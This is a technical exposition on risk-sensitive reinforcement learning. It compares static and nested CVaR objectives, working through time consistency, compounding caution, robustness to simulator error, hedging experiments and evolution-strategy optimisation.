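Let $Z_0, Z_1, \dots, Z_T$ be the rewards of an episode, where $Z_t$ becomes known at time $t$. A conditional risk measure $\rho_{t,T}$ maps the rewards from time $t$ onwards to a value that can depend only on what has happened up to time $t$. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, work with costs and interpret this value as a charge the agent would accept at time $t$ instead of the costs to come. For rewards, it is the guaranteed amount the agent would accept in exchange for the rest of the episode. A dynamic risk measure is a collection of conditional risk measures, one for each time step.

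Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, require three properties. Rewards that are all zero have the value zero. If one stream of rewards is at least as high as another in every case, its value is at least as high. And a reward that is already known simply adds to the value:

$$\rho_{t,T}(Z_t, Z_{t+1}, \dots, Z_T) = Z_t + \rho_{t,T}(0, Z_{t+1}, \dots, Z_T).$$

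A dynamic risk measure is time-consistent if, for every t and any two streams Z and W with $Z_t = W_t$,

$$\rho_{t+1,T}(Z_{t+1}, \dots, Z_T) \ge \rho_{t+1,T}(W_{t+1}, \dots, W_T) \;\Longrightarrow\; \rho_{t,T}(Z_t, \dots, Z_T) \ge \rho_{t,T}(W_t, \dots, W_T),$$

where the inequality on the left has to hold in every situation that can arise by time t + 1.

Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that these conditions force a recursion. The argument is short. Let $v = \rho_{t+1,T}(Z_{t+1}, \dots, Z_T)$ be the value that the stream will have at the next step, and imagine a second stream that pays $Z_t$ now, v at the next step and nothing afterwards. At time t + 1 both streams are worth exactly v, whatever has happened. Each is therefore at least as good as the other, and time consistency makes them equal at time t too:

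$$\rho_{t,T}(Z_t, \dots, Z_T) = Z_t + \rho_t(v), \qquad \text{where } \rho_t(v) = \rho_{t,T}(0, v, 0, \dots, 0).$$

The function $\rho_t$ measures risk only one step ahead, so it is called a one-step conditional risk measure. Applying the same argument to $v$, then to the value inside $v$, gives $Z_0 + \rho_0(Z_1 + \rho_1(Z_2 + \cdots))$.

To choose actions this way, we need one more condition: the value of the remaining rewards must depend on the past only through the current state. Ruszczyński and Zhang call risk measures of this type Markov risk measures. For rewards, the best achievable value from state s is then

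$$V_t(s) = \max_a \rho_t\big(r + V_{t+1}(s')\big),$$

where r and s′ are the random reward and next state that follow action a, and V is zero once the episode is over. It is safe to maximise separately at every step because raising the value of a next state can never lower the value of the current one. If $\rho_t$ is the mean, this is ordinary dynamic programming. If $\rho_t$ is CVaR at level α, it is nested CVaR.

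### A dynamic measure that isn't nested

CVaR recomputed at each step from the remaining rewards is also a dynamic risk measure, but it is not time-consistent, as the two-reward task showed.

*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) gives an example that makes the cause easier to see. Restated with coins, the example is a bet that loses 100 if two tosses of a coin differ and nothing if they match. The coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6, but nobody knows which, and the risk measure takes the lower of the two expected returns. After the first toss, the less favourable bias makes a mismatch 60 per cent likely, so the bet is worth −60. Before the first toss, both biases make a mismatch 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 per cent likely, so the bet is worth −48. The bet therefore looks better than a certain loss of 50 before the first toss and worse after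 it, whichever way the coin lands.

The bias that makes the bet worst depends on the first toss. After heads it is 0.4, because tails is then more likely, and after tails it is 0.6. The assessment at the start has to use one bias for both tosses, while the later assessments each use whichever bias is worse after the first toss. The nested version considers every combination of a bias for the first toss, a bias after heads and a bias after tails, which makes eight possibilities instead of two. It values the bet at −60 at every stage, which removes the time inconsistency, but only by including coins that change their bias between tosses.

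### Nested CVaR in the two-reward task

In the two-reward task, the agent first receives 0 or 10 by chance, then chooses between a certain 2 and a gamble on 10 or −4. The recursion starts with the choice. At α = 0.5, the certain reward is worth 2 and the gamble is worth −4, so the agent takes the certain reward and the state is worth 2. One step earlier, the possible totals are 0 + 2 and 10 + 2, and the worse half of those is 2.

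| Policy | Static CVaR at 0.5 | Nested CVaR at 0.5 | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always risky | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| Risky only after a 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Risky only after a 0 | 3 | −4 | −4 |

"Always safe" has the highest nested CVaR. Its static CVaR is 1 point lower than that of the policy that maximises static CVaR, but its worst return is 2 instead of −4. The policy that maximises static CVaR is one of the two worst under nested CVaR. Its winning gambles don't raise its nested CVaR, because the calculation reduces the gamble to −4 before taking the first reward into account.

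In the table, "risky only after a 10" has the same nested value as "always safe", because the first step discards everything that follows a 10. The recursion still selects the safe action after a 10, because it finds the best action in every state, including states that don't affect the value at the start. A search that scored whole policies by their nested value at the start would not distinguish the two policies.

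### How caution compounds

Suppose the policy is fixed and, for simplicity, that the outcomes of each step have a continuous distribution. At each step, nested CVaR averages over the worst share α of what can happen from there. After T steps, the average therefore includes only episodes in which every step's outcome was in the worst share α of that step's possibilities. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the nested value as the reward collected when the agent moves to the worst α-portion of states at each step.

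These episodes make up a share $\alpha^T$ of all episodes, so each counts for $\alpha^{-T}$ times its ordinary weight. Their mean can't be lower than the mean of the worst episodes that make up the same share. Hence

$$\text{nested CVaR}_\alpha(R) \;\ge\; \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha^T}(R).$$

*Martingale Characterizations of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization Problems* (Pichler and Schlotter, 2018) gives the general version, taken from Xin and Shapiro, in which the level can differ between steps and the product of the levels replaces $\alpha^T$. In the two-reward task, $\alpha^T$ is 0.25, and the two sides are equal for "risky only after a 0" because the worst quarter of its returns consists of the −4s.

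Nested CVaR at level 0.95 can be far from risk-neutral over a whole episode, even though it ignores only the best 5 per cent of outcomes at each step. Over 100 steps, it can be as low as the mean return of the worst 0.6 per cent of episodes, because 0.95 to the power 100 is about 0.006. With 200 shorter steps, it can be as low as the mean of the worst 0.0035 per cent, which gives each of those episodes about 28,500 times its ordinary weight.

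Nested CVaR at 0.95 leaves out the best 5 per cent of outcomes at each step, so over 100 steps it averages the 0.6 per cent of episodes that have no such lucky step. Most of these episodes aren't among the very worst, so nested CVaR is usually higher than the mean of the worst 0.6 per cent of returns. Suppose each step adds independent, normally distributed noise to the return. Nested CVaR is then 1.1 standard deviations of the return below the mean, while the mean of the worst 0.6 per cent of returns is 2.8 standard deviations below. Static CVaR at 0.95 is only 0.11 below, so nesting still makes the penalty ten times as large.

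This makes α hard to choose. A static level of 0.1 means the worst tenth of episodes, but a nested level has no such simple interpretation. Iancu and colleagues note that even if every step uses the same familiar risk measure, the combined measure bears no immediate relation to it. Managers they spoke to suspected that compounding would make the assessments "overly conservative".

### The step length becomes part of the objective

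A nested risk measure must specify when risk is assessed. *Quantification of Risk in Classical Models of Finance* (2020) defines one for a given list of time points. In a turn-based game the list is obvious, but a robot's controller can run ten or a hundred times a second, so the list has to be chosen.

Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026), in *Distributional Deep Hedging*, work out what happens as the steps get shorter. A trader who has sold a financial contract holds other assets to offset its risk, and rebalances them on N dates. The total hedging error has standard deviation σ and is the sum of N independent increments, so each increment has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. CVaR grows in proportion to the size of a gamble, and the nested CVaR of independent increments is the sum of their separate CVaRs. The total is therefore

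$$N \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \times \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\zeta) = \sqrt{N}\,\sigma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\zeta),$$

where ζ is an increment rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its CVaR is negative for any α below 1, so the nested value falls without limit as N grows. The static CVaR of the same total error settles at a fixed number.

With normal increments and α = 0.95, static CVaR is −0.11σ however often the trader rebalances. Nested CVaR is −1.1σ with 100 rebalancing dates, −2.2σ with 400 and −10.9σ with 10,000, although the overall uncertainty is the same in each case. Cherrat and colleagues say they optimise a static objective because nested CVaR depends on the number of dates.

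For a robot, doubling the control frequency while the physical noise stays the same raises the nested penalty by 41 per cent. A policy that was worth its risk at the old frequency may not be at the new one. The designer could compensate by moving α closer to 1. For normal noise, a level of about 0.967 over 200 steps gives the same penalty as 0.95 over 100. But this correction depends on the kind of risk, and it would be wrong for the falls in the example after next.

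### Nesting is not always more cautious

At the same α, nested CVaR can be more or less cautious than static CVaR, though many descriptions present it as the stricter choice. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, call it "a more cautious approach" that keeps the agent out of catastrophic states throughout the episode. Rigter's wording is safer, saying only that nested CVaR can be much more conservative.

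Suppose an episode enters branch A or branch B with equal probability. Branch A pays −100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise 0. Branch B always pays −10. At α = 0.5, the CVaR within branch A is

$$\frac{0.04 \times (-100) + 0.46 \times 0}{0.5} = -8,$$

and within branch B it is −10. The worse half of these two values is branch B alone, so nested CVaR is −10. Seen from the start, however, the returns are −100 with probability 0.02, −10 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.48. Static CVaR is

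$$\frac{0.02 \times (-100) + 0.48 \times (-10)}{0.5} = -13.6.$$

The static calculation takes the worst returns from both branches, so its tail contains every −100, and the rest of the tail is −10s. The nested calculation first reduces branch A to a single number, −8, which combines the −100s with many harmless outcomes. It then compares whole branches, and its tail excludes the −100s because A looks better than B.

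This can change the decision. An agent that can take a certain −12 instead of the gamble would do so under static CVaR. Under nested CVaR, it would keep the gamble, despite the 2 per cent chance of losing 100.

Iancu and colleagues prove that applying a risk measure such as CVaR at every step can overestimate or underestimate risk compared with applying it once. They also identify combinations that err in only one direction. With two steps, using CVaR at one and the mean at the other is never more cautious than static CVaR, while using CVaR at the first and the worst case at the last is never less cautious. The order matters in the second combination. With the worst case first and CVaR second, the example above still comes out at −10, because branch A has already become −8.

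The same thing happens with a robot that might fall. Suppose a delivery takes 100 steps, the chance of a fall is 0.001 at each step, and a fall ends the episode with a return of −20, while a delivery without a fall returns 0. About 9.5 per cent of episodes end in a fall. At α = 0.1, static CVaR is −19.0, since falls fill nearly all of the worst tenth. Nested CVaR multiplies the chance of a fall at each step by 10, which makes it 0.01, and gives

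$$-20 \times (1 - 0.99^{100}) = -12.7.$$

It is less cautious because a late fall comes after many steps without one. At each of those steps, the calculation reduces the weight given to not falling, so later falls count for less than ten times their ordinary weight.

Compounding is therefore strong when many small misfortunes add up and weak when the danger is a single event that ends the episode. Step length also matters much less for the fall than for noise. If 200 half-length steps each carry half the risk, nested CVaR is still −12.7. Raising α to keep the noise penalty constant at a higher control frequency would make the robot less careful about falling.

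### What the best policy looks like, and how much data it takes to find

The recursion picks one action for each state and time step, so some optimal policy is deterministic and Markov, meaning it ignores earlier history. Randomising can't help under Deng and colleagues' definition, because a policy that randomises in a state gets the average of its actions' risk values, which can't exceed the value of the best action. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) extends the existence of optimal Markov policies to continuous states and unbounded costs, under continuity and compactness conditions. It also shows that, for risk measures such as CVaR, the same rule for choosing actions can be optimal at every step of an endless discounted task in an unchanging environment.

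A network that optimises nested CVaR therefore doesn't need the running return as an input, unlike one that optimises static CVaR. Points already collected add the same amount to the value of every action, so they can't change which action is best. The network needs the state and, in an episode of fixed length, the time.

Learning a policy that maximises nested CVaR can require much more data than learning one that maximises the mean. Nested CVaR equals the mean return in a version of the environment where an opponent can multiply the probability of any next state by up to 1/α, choosing afresh at every step. The learner has to know the real transition probabilities well enough to predict what this opponent would do, and the opponent concentrates on rare transitions, which take more data to estimate.

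Deng and colleagues study a learner with a generative model, a simulator that can produce a random next state for any chosen state and action. Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, γ the discount factor and ε the permitted error in the value. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their method needs at most

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\alpha^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, and there are environments in which no method can manage with fewer than

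$$\frac{(1-\gamma\alpha)\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Maximising the mean takes about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples. With γ = 0.99 (a horizon of about 100 steps) and α = 0.1, nested CVaR needs between 900 and 10,000 times as many samples as the mean, according to these formulas. If α is at least γ, it needs no more than the mean does.

At the other extreme, α may be smaller than the probability of every possible transition. CVaR is then the value of the worst possible next state, and the task is to maximise the lowest possible return. Deng and colleagues show that this takes about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest of those probabilities. The number of samples no longer depends on the error ε because the learner only needs to find out which transitions are possible, not how likely they are.

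Without a generative model, the learner has to start each episode from the beginning and can't choose which states to visit. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* gives earlier bounds for this setting, which grow exponentially with the number of steps H. As Deng and colleagues convert them, the lower bound contains the factor $\alpha^{-(H-1)}$, which is about 524,000 for α = 0.5 and 20 steps. The nested value can depend on a state that the agent reaches only if every earlier step goes badly, and the agent may need that many episodes to see it once.

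Ruszczyński and Zhang's bound, in a paper revised in November 2026, has a similar factor for a different one-step measure, the expected value of the worst among N randomly drawn next states. This measure can multiply an outcome's weight by up to N, as CVaR can by up to 1/α. Over K episodes, their method's total shortfall against the best policy grows at most in proportion to $d^{3/2} H N^{H-1}\sqrt{K}$, where d is the number of features that describe a state and action. Even N = 2 gives the same factor of 524,000 over 20 steps. This is only an upper bound, so a better method might avoid the exponential growth. For nested CVaR, the lower bound shows that no method can avoid it in the worst environments, including an evolution strategy that runs whole episodes and uses only their returns.

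## What each class protects against

Nested CVaR equals the mean return in an environment where an opponent changes the probabilities at every step, within a limit that resets each time. For static CVaR, a single limit applies to the opponent's changes over the whole episode. This difference determines which simulator errors each measure protects against and what an operator can expect midway through an episode.

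### An adversary with a budget

CVaR at level α is the lowest mean that an imagined adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes within a limit:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{\xi} E[\xi R], \qquad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \qquad E[\xi] = 1.$$

The multiplier ξ can differ between outcomes, but it must average 1 so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. The delivery robot gets −20 for a fall, which has probability 0.05, and 0 for arriving late. At α = 0.1, the adversary can make any outcome up to ten times as likely. It does best by raising the probability of a fall to 0.5 and giving the other 0.5 to late arrivals. The mean is then −10, which is the CVaR.

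Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, spread this budget over the steps of an episode. Their adversary can multiply the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of the multipliers along any one episode must be at most 1/α. An episode's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so the product of the multipliers is the multiplier for the whole episode. The lowest mean return the adversary can produce is therefore the static CVaR.

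Under nested CVaR the limit of 1/α applies to each transition separately, so the allowance renews at every step.

In the two-reward task, the first reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the plan with the best static CVaR at α = 0.5 is to gamble on 10 or −4 after a 0. The static adversary can double the probability of an episode only once. It uses that doubling to make the 0 certain, so the gamble keeps its even odds and the plan is worth 3. The nested adversary can double probabilities again at the second step, so it makes both the 0 and the −4 certain, and the plan is worth −4.

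The static adversary also needs memory. Suppose the policy always gambles and α = 0.75. The returns are −4, 6, 10 and 20 with equal probability, and CVaR is 4, the mean of the lowest three. To reach 4, the adversary has to rule out a winning gamble after a 10 but allow one after a 0. With the same odds in both cases, it could lower the mean only to about 5.7. Chow and colleagues write each multiplier as a function of the previous and next states alone, but their proof needs an adversary whose multipliers can also depend on earlier history.

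There are also intermediate adversaries. Rigter describes a model called "lightning does not strike twice", which limits how many times the environment can depart from its expected behaviour during an episode.

### Which simulator errors each measure covers

Suppose we train a policy in a simulator and then run it in the real world. If every episode is at most 1/α times as likely in reality as in the simulator, the static adversary could have chosen the ratios of real to simulated probability as its multipliers. The real mean return is therefore at least the static CVaR in the simulator, and maximising that CVaR raises this lower bound. The policy's action probabilities are the same in both places and cancel out, so the ratios depend only on the simulator's errors about the environment.

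The same argument applies to nested CVaR at each transition. If no transition is more than 1/α times as likely in reality as in the simulator, the real mean return is at least the nested CVaR.

These conditions suit different kinds of error. For example, an episode might have 100 steps, each of which adds 1 or −1 to the return. The simulator gives both equal probability, but in reality the −1 comes up 60 per cent of the time. No transition is more than 1.2 times as likely in reality as in the simulator, so nested CVaR at level 1/1.2, or about 0.83, protects against this error. Its value is −20, which equals the real mean return.

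Static CVaR at level 0.1 gives −17.5, and the real mean is below that. The guarantee doesn't apply because the episode in which every step goes badly is about 83 million (1.2^100) times as likely in reality. The gap widens in longer episodes, because a steady bias lowers the mean in proportion to the number of steps, while static CVaR falls only in proportion to the square root of that number. At 400 steps, the real mean is −80 and the static CVaR is about −35.

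Suppose the simulator is right about those 100 steps but wrong about one wet patch, where the robot is ten times as likely to slip as the simulator predicts. Static CVaR at 0.1 covers this error if the robot crosses the patch once per episode. Nested CVaR also needs a level of 0.1 to cover it. If that level applies everywhere, the adversary makes each of the other 100 steps a loss, which contributes −100 to the floor. The designer could use the cautious level only at the patch, but that requires knowing where the simulator is wrong.

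Sometimes both measures protect against an error, but nested CVaR gives a more accurate floor on the mean return. In the earlier delivery example, the robot has a 0.001 chance of falling at each of 100 steps, and a fall ends the episode with a return of −20. At α = 0.1, static CVaR is −19.0 and nested CVaR is −12.7. If falls are actually ten times as likely at every step, the mean return is −12.7, which equals nested CVaR and is well above static CVaR.

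Neither measure protects against an event that has zero probability in the simulator, because multiplying zero by any weight still gives zero. This matters most for simulators with little randomness. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, only one return is possible, so CVaR equals the mean at every level and optimising it adds no protection. The designer has to put the uncertainty into the simulator first, for instance by varying the friction or the weight of the load between episodes.

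The floors above apply only to the real mean. A floor for the worst tenth of real episodes requires a budget that covers both bad luck and simulator error. Suppose any episode can be up to twice as likely in reality as in the simulator. Restricting attention to the worst tenth multiplies an episode's probability by up to 10, and simulator error can double it again, so training needs a limit of 20, or α = 0.05. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) uses the adversary form in a similar way to turn CVaR under a fixed error budget into an ordinary risk-sensitive problem. It treats errors that depend on the agent's decisions as a separate, harder case.

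### Tests with altered environments

Chow and colleagues tested this kind of robustness on a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, where the vehicle moves in a random direction 5 per cent of the time. Using the original map, they computed one policy to minimise mean cost and another to minimise static CVaR at α = 0.11. They ran each policy 400 times on maps where each obstacle had a 50 per cent chance of being moved by one cell. The mean-cost policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy failed 5 times. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was only 4 per cent higher (18.9 against 18.1).

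This is a large improvement, but the floor derived above doesn't explain it. A moved obstacle causes a crash in a cell where a crash was impossible on the original map, and reweighting the original episodes can't produce such a crash. A simpler explanation is that random moves make it risky to pass close to an obstacle, so the cautious route stays farther from obstacles, which also helps when the map is wrong. Hau and colleagues later showed that the dynamic programme used to compute the policy can miss the best CVaR, but this doesn't affect the failure counts.

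*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) builds the static adversary into training. The method generates whole trajectories at once with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and gradually removes it. It steers the model towards low-return trajectories by giving each one a weight that shrinks exponentially as its return rises, then trains the policy on the results. These weights replace CVaR's sharp cutoff between the tail and everything else with a gradual transition. In simulated control tasks with altered physics, the method was more robust than the earlier methods it was compared with.

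A model that generates whole trajectories suits a budget for the whole episode. It also avoids the build-up of small errors common in models that predict one step at a time and use each prediction as the next input. Some of the generated trajectories come from regions the agent hasn't explored, so it may also cover a few events that a fixed simulator would leave out.

### What an operator can check, and what holds midway

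An operator can check static CVaR against records. Given logs of 1,000 deliveries, the operator averages the 100 lowest returns and compares the result with the CVaR from training. A large gap means that the simulator was wrong or that conditions have changed.

The operator cannot check nested CVaR this way, because its value is not a statistic of episode returns. To check it, the operator would need to know how likely each next state was at every step.

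Nested CVaR instead gives a lower bound on the mean remaining reward in every state. The bound is the state's nested value, and it holds as long as the simulator's errors stay within the limit. Static CVaR describes complete episodes seen from the start. It places no separate limit on what can happen after an episode has begun badly, and the best static plan may well involve gambling at that point.

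Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, show the resulting behaviour in a small grid. The agent starts in the top row. Leaving on the right earns 3, leaving on the left costs 2, and falling off the bottom into lava costs 15. Each move can knock the agent down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so. Gagne and Dayan compare three ways of using CVaR at α = 0.18:

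- The precommitted agent maximises static CVaR from the start. It heads right from every cell, even in the bottom row next to the lava.
- The fixed agent recomputes CVaR of the remaining return in each state. It sets off to the right but turns back if it gets knocked down.
- The nested agent heads left and quits from the start.

An agent that started in the bottom row and maximised static CVaR from there would quit too. The precommitted agent carries on because episodes that reach the bottom row are already in the bad tail, and within that tail going right gives a better average return. An operator who sees the robot walking along the edge of the lava will probably want to stop it, and the fixed agent turns back without being told.

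### A sure loss of 4 to avoid a remote loss of 5

Gagne and Dayan's best-known objection to nesting comes from a second example, with α = 0.1. The agent can accept a certain loss of 4 or take a risky route. The risky route pays 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise it leads to a state where the agent can choose an action that loses 5 if three further draws all go badly and pays 0 if they don't. Each draw goes badly with probability 0.1, so the chance of losing 5, seen from the start, is one in 10,000.

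The nested agent takes the certain loss of 4 because it values the risky route at −5. The bad branch at each of the four stages has probability 0.1, which is exactly the share of outcomes that CVaR at level 0.1 keeps, so the −5 carries back to the start unchanged. The static CVaR of the same route is −0.005.

Losing 4 for certain to avoid such a small chance of losing 5 looks absurd, but the example depends heavily on the exact value of α. At α = 0.11 the final draw is worth −4.5, the one before it −4.1, the one before that −3.8, and the whole route −3.2, so the nested agent takes the risky route. The example shows that a level suited to whole episodes can be far too cautious when applied at every step, but not that nested CVaR is unreasonable at every level.

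### Zhang and Godin's hedging experiment

The most detailed recent comparison comes from finance. In *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, Zhang and Godin (2026) trained agents to protect a trader who has sold an option on a basket of four bank stocks. If the basket is worth more than 100 dollars after a year, the trader must pay the buyer the difference. The option's initial price is about 12 dollars. The agent reduces the trader's risk by trading the four stocks on each of 252 days, at a cost of 0.1 per cent per trade. Zhang and Godin fitted the simulated stock prices to ten years of market data.

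They trained static and nested CVaR agents at levels of 92.5, 95, 97.5 and 99 per cent for losses, which correspond to α = 0.075, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01 here. The static agents learned by differentiating through the simulator. The nested agents used risk critics, which are learned functions that estimate the risk of continuing from a given state. There were six versions of the nested agent, each with a different formula for fitting the critic. Each agent was tested on 10,000 episodes. The table gives the mean loss in dollars over the worst fraction α of those episodes, so lower is better.

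| α in training and testing | Static | Nested, range over six versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 3.76 | 4.31 to 4.58 |
| 0.05 | 4.16 | 4.84 to 5.37 |
| 0.025 | 4.81 | 6.30 to 6.90 |
| 0.01 | 9.42 | 8.77 to 11.05 |

The static agent had the lower terminal risk at the first three levels, as expected, since it trained to minimise that risk. At α = 0.01, four of the six nested versions beat it. This must be a failure of training, because the static agent trained at α = 0.075 had a mean loss of only 5.29 over the worst 1 per cent of episodes. Zhang and Godin suggest that training at such an extreme level provides too few tail episodes to learn from.

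The static agents also made an average profit of 0.14 to 0.29 dollars, while the nested agents lost an average of 0.96 to 2.42 dollars. In most cases the nested agents' results varied less. At α = 0.05, the standard deviation was 1.71 to 1.94 dollars for the nested agents and 2.64 dollars for the static agent.

Zhang and Godin then tested the same agents on options with less time to expiry. The next table shows the mean loss over the worst 5 per cent of episodes for the agents trained at α = 0.05.

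| Months to expiry | Static | Nested, range over six versions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.16 | 4.84 to 5.37 |
| 10 | 4.16 | 4.34 to 4.84 |
| 8 | 4.22 | 3.93 to 4.37 |
| 6 | 4.35 | 3.64 to 3.98 |
| 4 | 4.60 | 3.58 to 3.81 |
| 2 | 4.63 | 3.58 to 3.68 |

The nested agents' risk falls as the option gets shorter, while the static agent's risk rises. Risk also rises for the static agents trained at α = 0.075 and 0.025, but for the one trained at α = 0.01 it falls from 9.11 dollars with ten months to run to 7.65 dollars with two. With four months or less to run, every nested version has a lower risk than the static agent trained at the same level. With six months to run, 21 of the 24 nested versions do.

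Zhang and Godin attribute this to the static agent holding more stock. Stocks rise on average in their simulator, and over a year the accumulated gains help offset a large loss at the end. However, the position's value swings more along the way, and an option with two months to run leaves little time for gains to accumulate.

Two details of the experiment favour the nested agents. The shorter tests used static agents trained on one-year options, and a static agent trained on two-month options would probably do better in them. The networks' inputs also left out the trader's cash account, because adding a known sum to the outcome shifts CVaR by the same sum. This justifies the omission for nested CVaR, but a policy that maximises static CVaR generally needs the running return. The static agent could infer some of that return from the stock prices, but it may have missed a better policy.

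The results therefore support nested training for a policy that may have to take over partway through, or whose owner may have to close the position early, but not for a trader who will certainly hold the option for the full year and cares only about the final result.

The nested value also bears little resemblance to an actual loss. At α = 0.05, the critics' estimates of the nested risk ranged from 108 to 138 dollars, compared with a static CVaR of about 16 dollars. (Both figures exclude the price the buyer paid for the option, so they are higher than those in the tables.) Across all four levels, the nested figure was 5 to 19 times the static one. The nested risk was also hard to estimate. For one version, the critic's estimate was 108 dollars, while a slower method based on extra simulations gave 154.

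### Which class suits safety-critical control?

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, make the fullest case for nesting in robotics. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires the owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs a robot may cause. They propose six axioms for setting the deposit:

1. A robot that costs at least as much as another in every situation needs at least as large a deposit.
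2. Adding a known cost raises the deposit by that amount.
3. Multiplying all costs by a factor multiplies the deposit by the same factor.
4. Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
5. If the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
6. Two robots with the same probability distribution of costs need the same deposit.

CVaR satisfies all six, and so does any weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The mean plus the variance, a common choice in robotics, fails the first. Suppose controller A has a loss of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and controller B has a loss of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. A is never worse than B, but it scores 3.75 and B scores 3.44, so a robot that minimises the mean plus the variance picks B.

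For tasks with many steps, Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying such a measure at each step, as nested CVaR does. They support this with an example in which a controller is unacceptable under static CVaR at the start but acceptable in every situation that can arise one step later. They also think that a decision shouldn't depend on events that can no longer happen. They concede that a nested measure is harder to interpret, and leave open whether a measure can be both consistent and easy to interpret.

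Nested CVaR would also cause a problem for their certification agency, because it satisfies the sixth axiom at each step but not for the total. In the earlier example with branches A and B, nested CVaR was −10, but it would be −13.6 if the robot learned the whole outcome in a single step. Two robots with identical records could therefore need different deposits, which is hard to defend if the deposit has to cover only the final bill. Different deposits make more sense if the agency can demand extra money midway, because the owner then has to be able to pay at every stage.

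Deng and colleagues support nesting for a different reason, arguing that static CVaR can let an agent visit catastrophic states as long as the total return stays acceptable. The lava example confirms this, but the delivery robot's falls showed that nested CVaR doesn't reliably keep an agent out of such states either.

Chow and colleagues describe nested risk as very conservative because, under it, the worst can happen at every step. Zhou and colleagues regard the risk of the whole return as the natural extension of ordinary reinforcement learning, which also judges a policy by its whole return.

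Evidence from human behaviour is not yet enough to choose between static and dynamic measures. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the risk measure from people's decisions. Gagne and Dayan fitted CVaR to the choices of 792 people in a two-stage task and found strong risk aversion in a large minority, but the task was too simple to distinguish static from nested CVaR.

The choice between the two classes therefore depends on more than whether a system is safety-critical. Static CVaR suits a controller that always finishes its episode and whose operator is accountable for results across all episodes. Nested CVaR is better when someone may interrupt the episode or take over partway through, or when the people affected by a bad start shouldn't have to bear extra risk to improve an average.

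### Harm that neither measure covers

Both measures use only the rewards. If a delivery robot scrapes the walls and the reward doesn't include the damage, no value of α will make the robot avoid scraping them. The size of each penalty also matters. In Chow and colleagues' grid, the penalty for a crash is 40 and the total penalty for a successful trip is about 18, so a crash counts as little more than two trips. They chose the crash penalty partly because a larger one would have slowed the computation. At α = 0.11 the adversary can make a crash about nine times as likely, but it can't increase the penalty.

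Later reward can also offset harm. A guaranteed loss of 20 followed by a guaranteed gain of 25 is worth 5 under both measures, even if the loss represents an injury. Nested CVaR is somewhat stricter when the later gain is uncertain, because it counts the gain at its CVaR, but a large enough gain still offsets the injury. If no amount of reward should offset a particular harm, the designer has to measure that harm separately and set a limit on it.

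Finally, neither measure includes the harm done while searching for a policy. If a search tries 100 candidates for 50 episodes each and the robot falls in 5 per cent of the episodes, every update causes about 250 falls. The candidates may also be worse than the policy the search is improving, as nearly all of them were for long stretches of Dailey and colleagues' runs. Searching in a simulator avoids these falls, but the safety of the finished policy then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

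## Three ways for an evolution strategy to optimise static CVaR

An evolution strategy can optimise static CVaR from returns alone, because CVaR depends only on the distribution of returns. It can estimate each candidate's CVaR from several episodes. It can search for a threshold along with the policy, so that one episode per candidate is enough. Or it can pool the episodes of all candidates and learn from the worst ones. The three methods maximise slightly different quantities, so they can end up with different policies. With any of them, the network may need its running return as an input.

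### Average each candidate's worst episodes

The most direct method uses an estimate of CVaR as the fitness:

1. Form the candidates $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$ as usual and run each for N episodes.
2. Set each candidate's fitness $F_i$ to the mean of its lowest k = αN returns. If αN isn't a whole number, give the last of these returns a fractional weight.
3. Update θ as usual.

*A policy gradient approach for optimization of smooth risk measures* (Vijayan and Prashanth, 2022) uses this scheme with mirrored pairs of perturbations and does not prescribe a particular risk estimate. *Simulation Optimization of Risk Measures with Adaptive Risk Levels* (Zhu, Hale and Zhou, 2016) also estimates CVaR separately for each candidate, but it adapts the whole distribution that candidates are sampled from.

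With unlimited episodes per candidate, the search maximises the average CVaR of the candidates around θ. With a limited number, the fitness overestimates CVaR on average, because CVaR is a maximum over targets z. The mean of the worst returns in a sample is the same maximum computed on that sample, and the best z for a sample partly fits random variation in its returns. With one episode per candidate, the worst return is the only return, so the search maximises the mean return.

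Take the delivery robot from the first example, which has a CVaR of −10 at α = 0.1. With ten episodes, its fitness is the lowest of ten returns. The robot falls with probability 0.05 and arrives on time with probability 0.8, so this averages

$$-20 \times (1 - 0.95^{10}) + 10 \times 0.8^{10} = -6.95.$$

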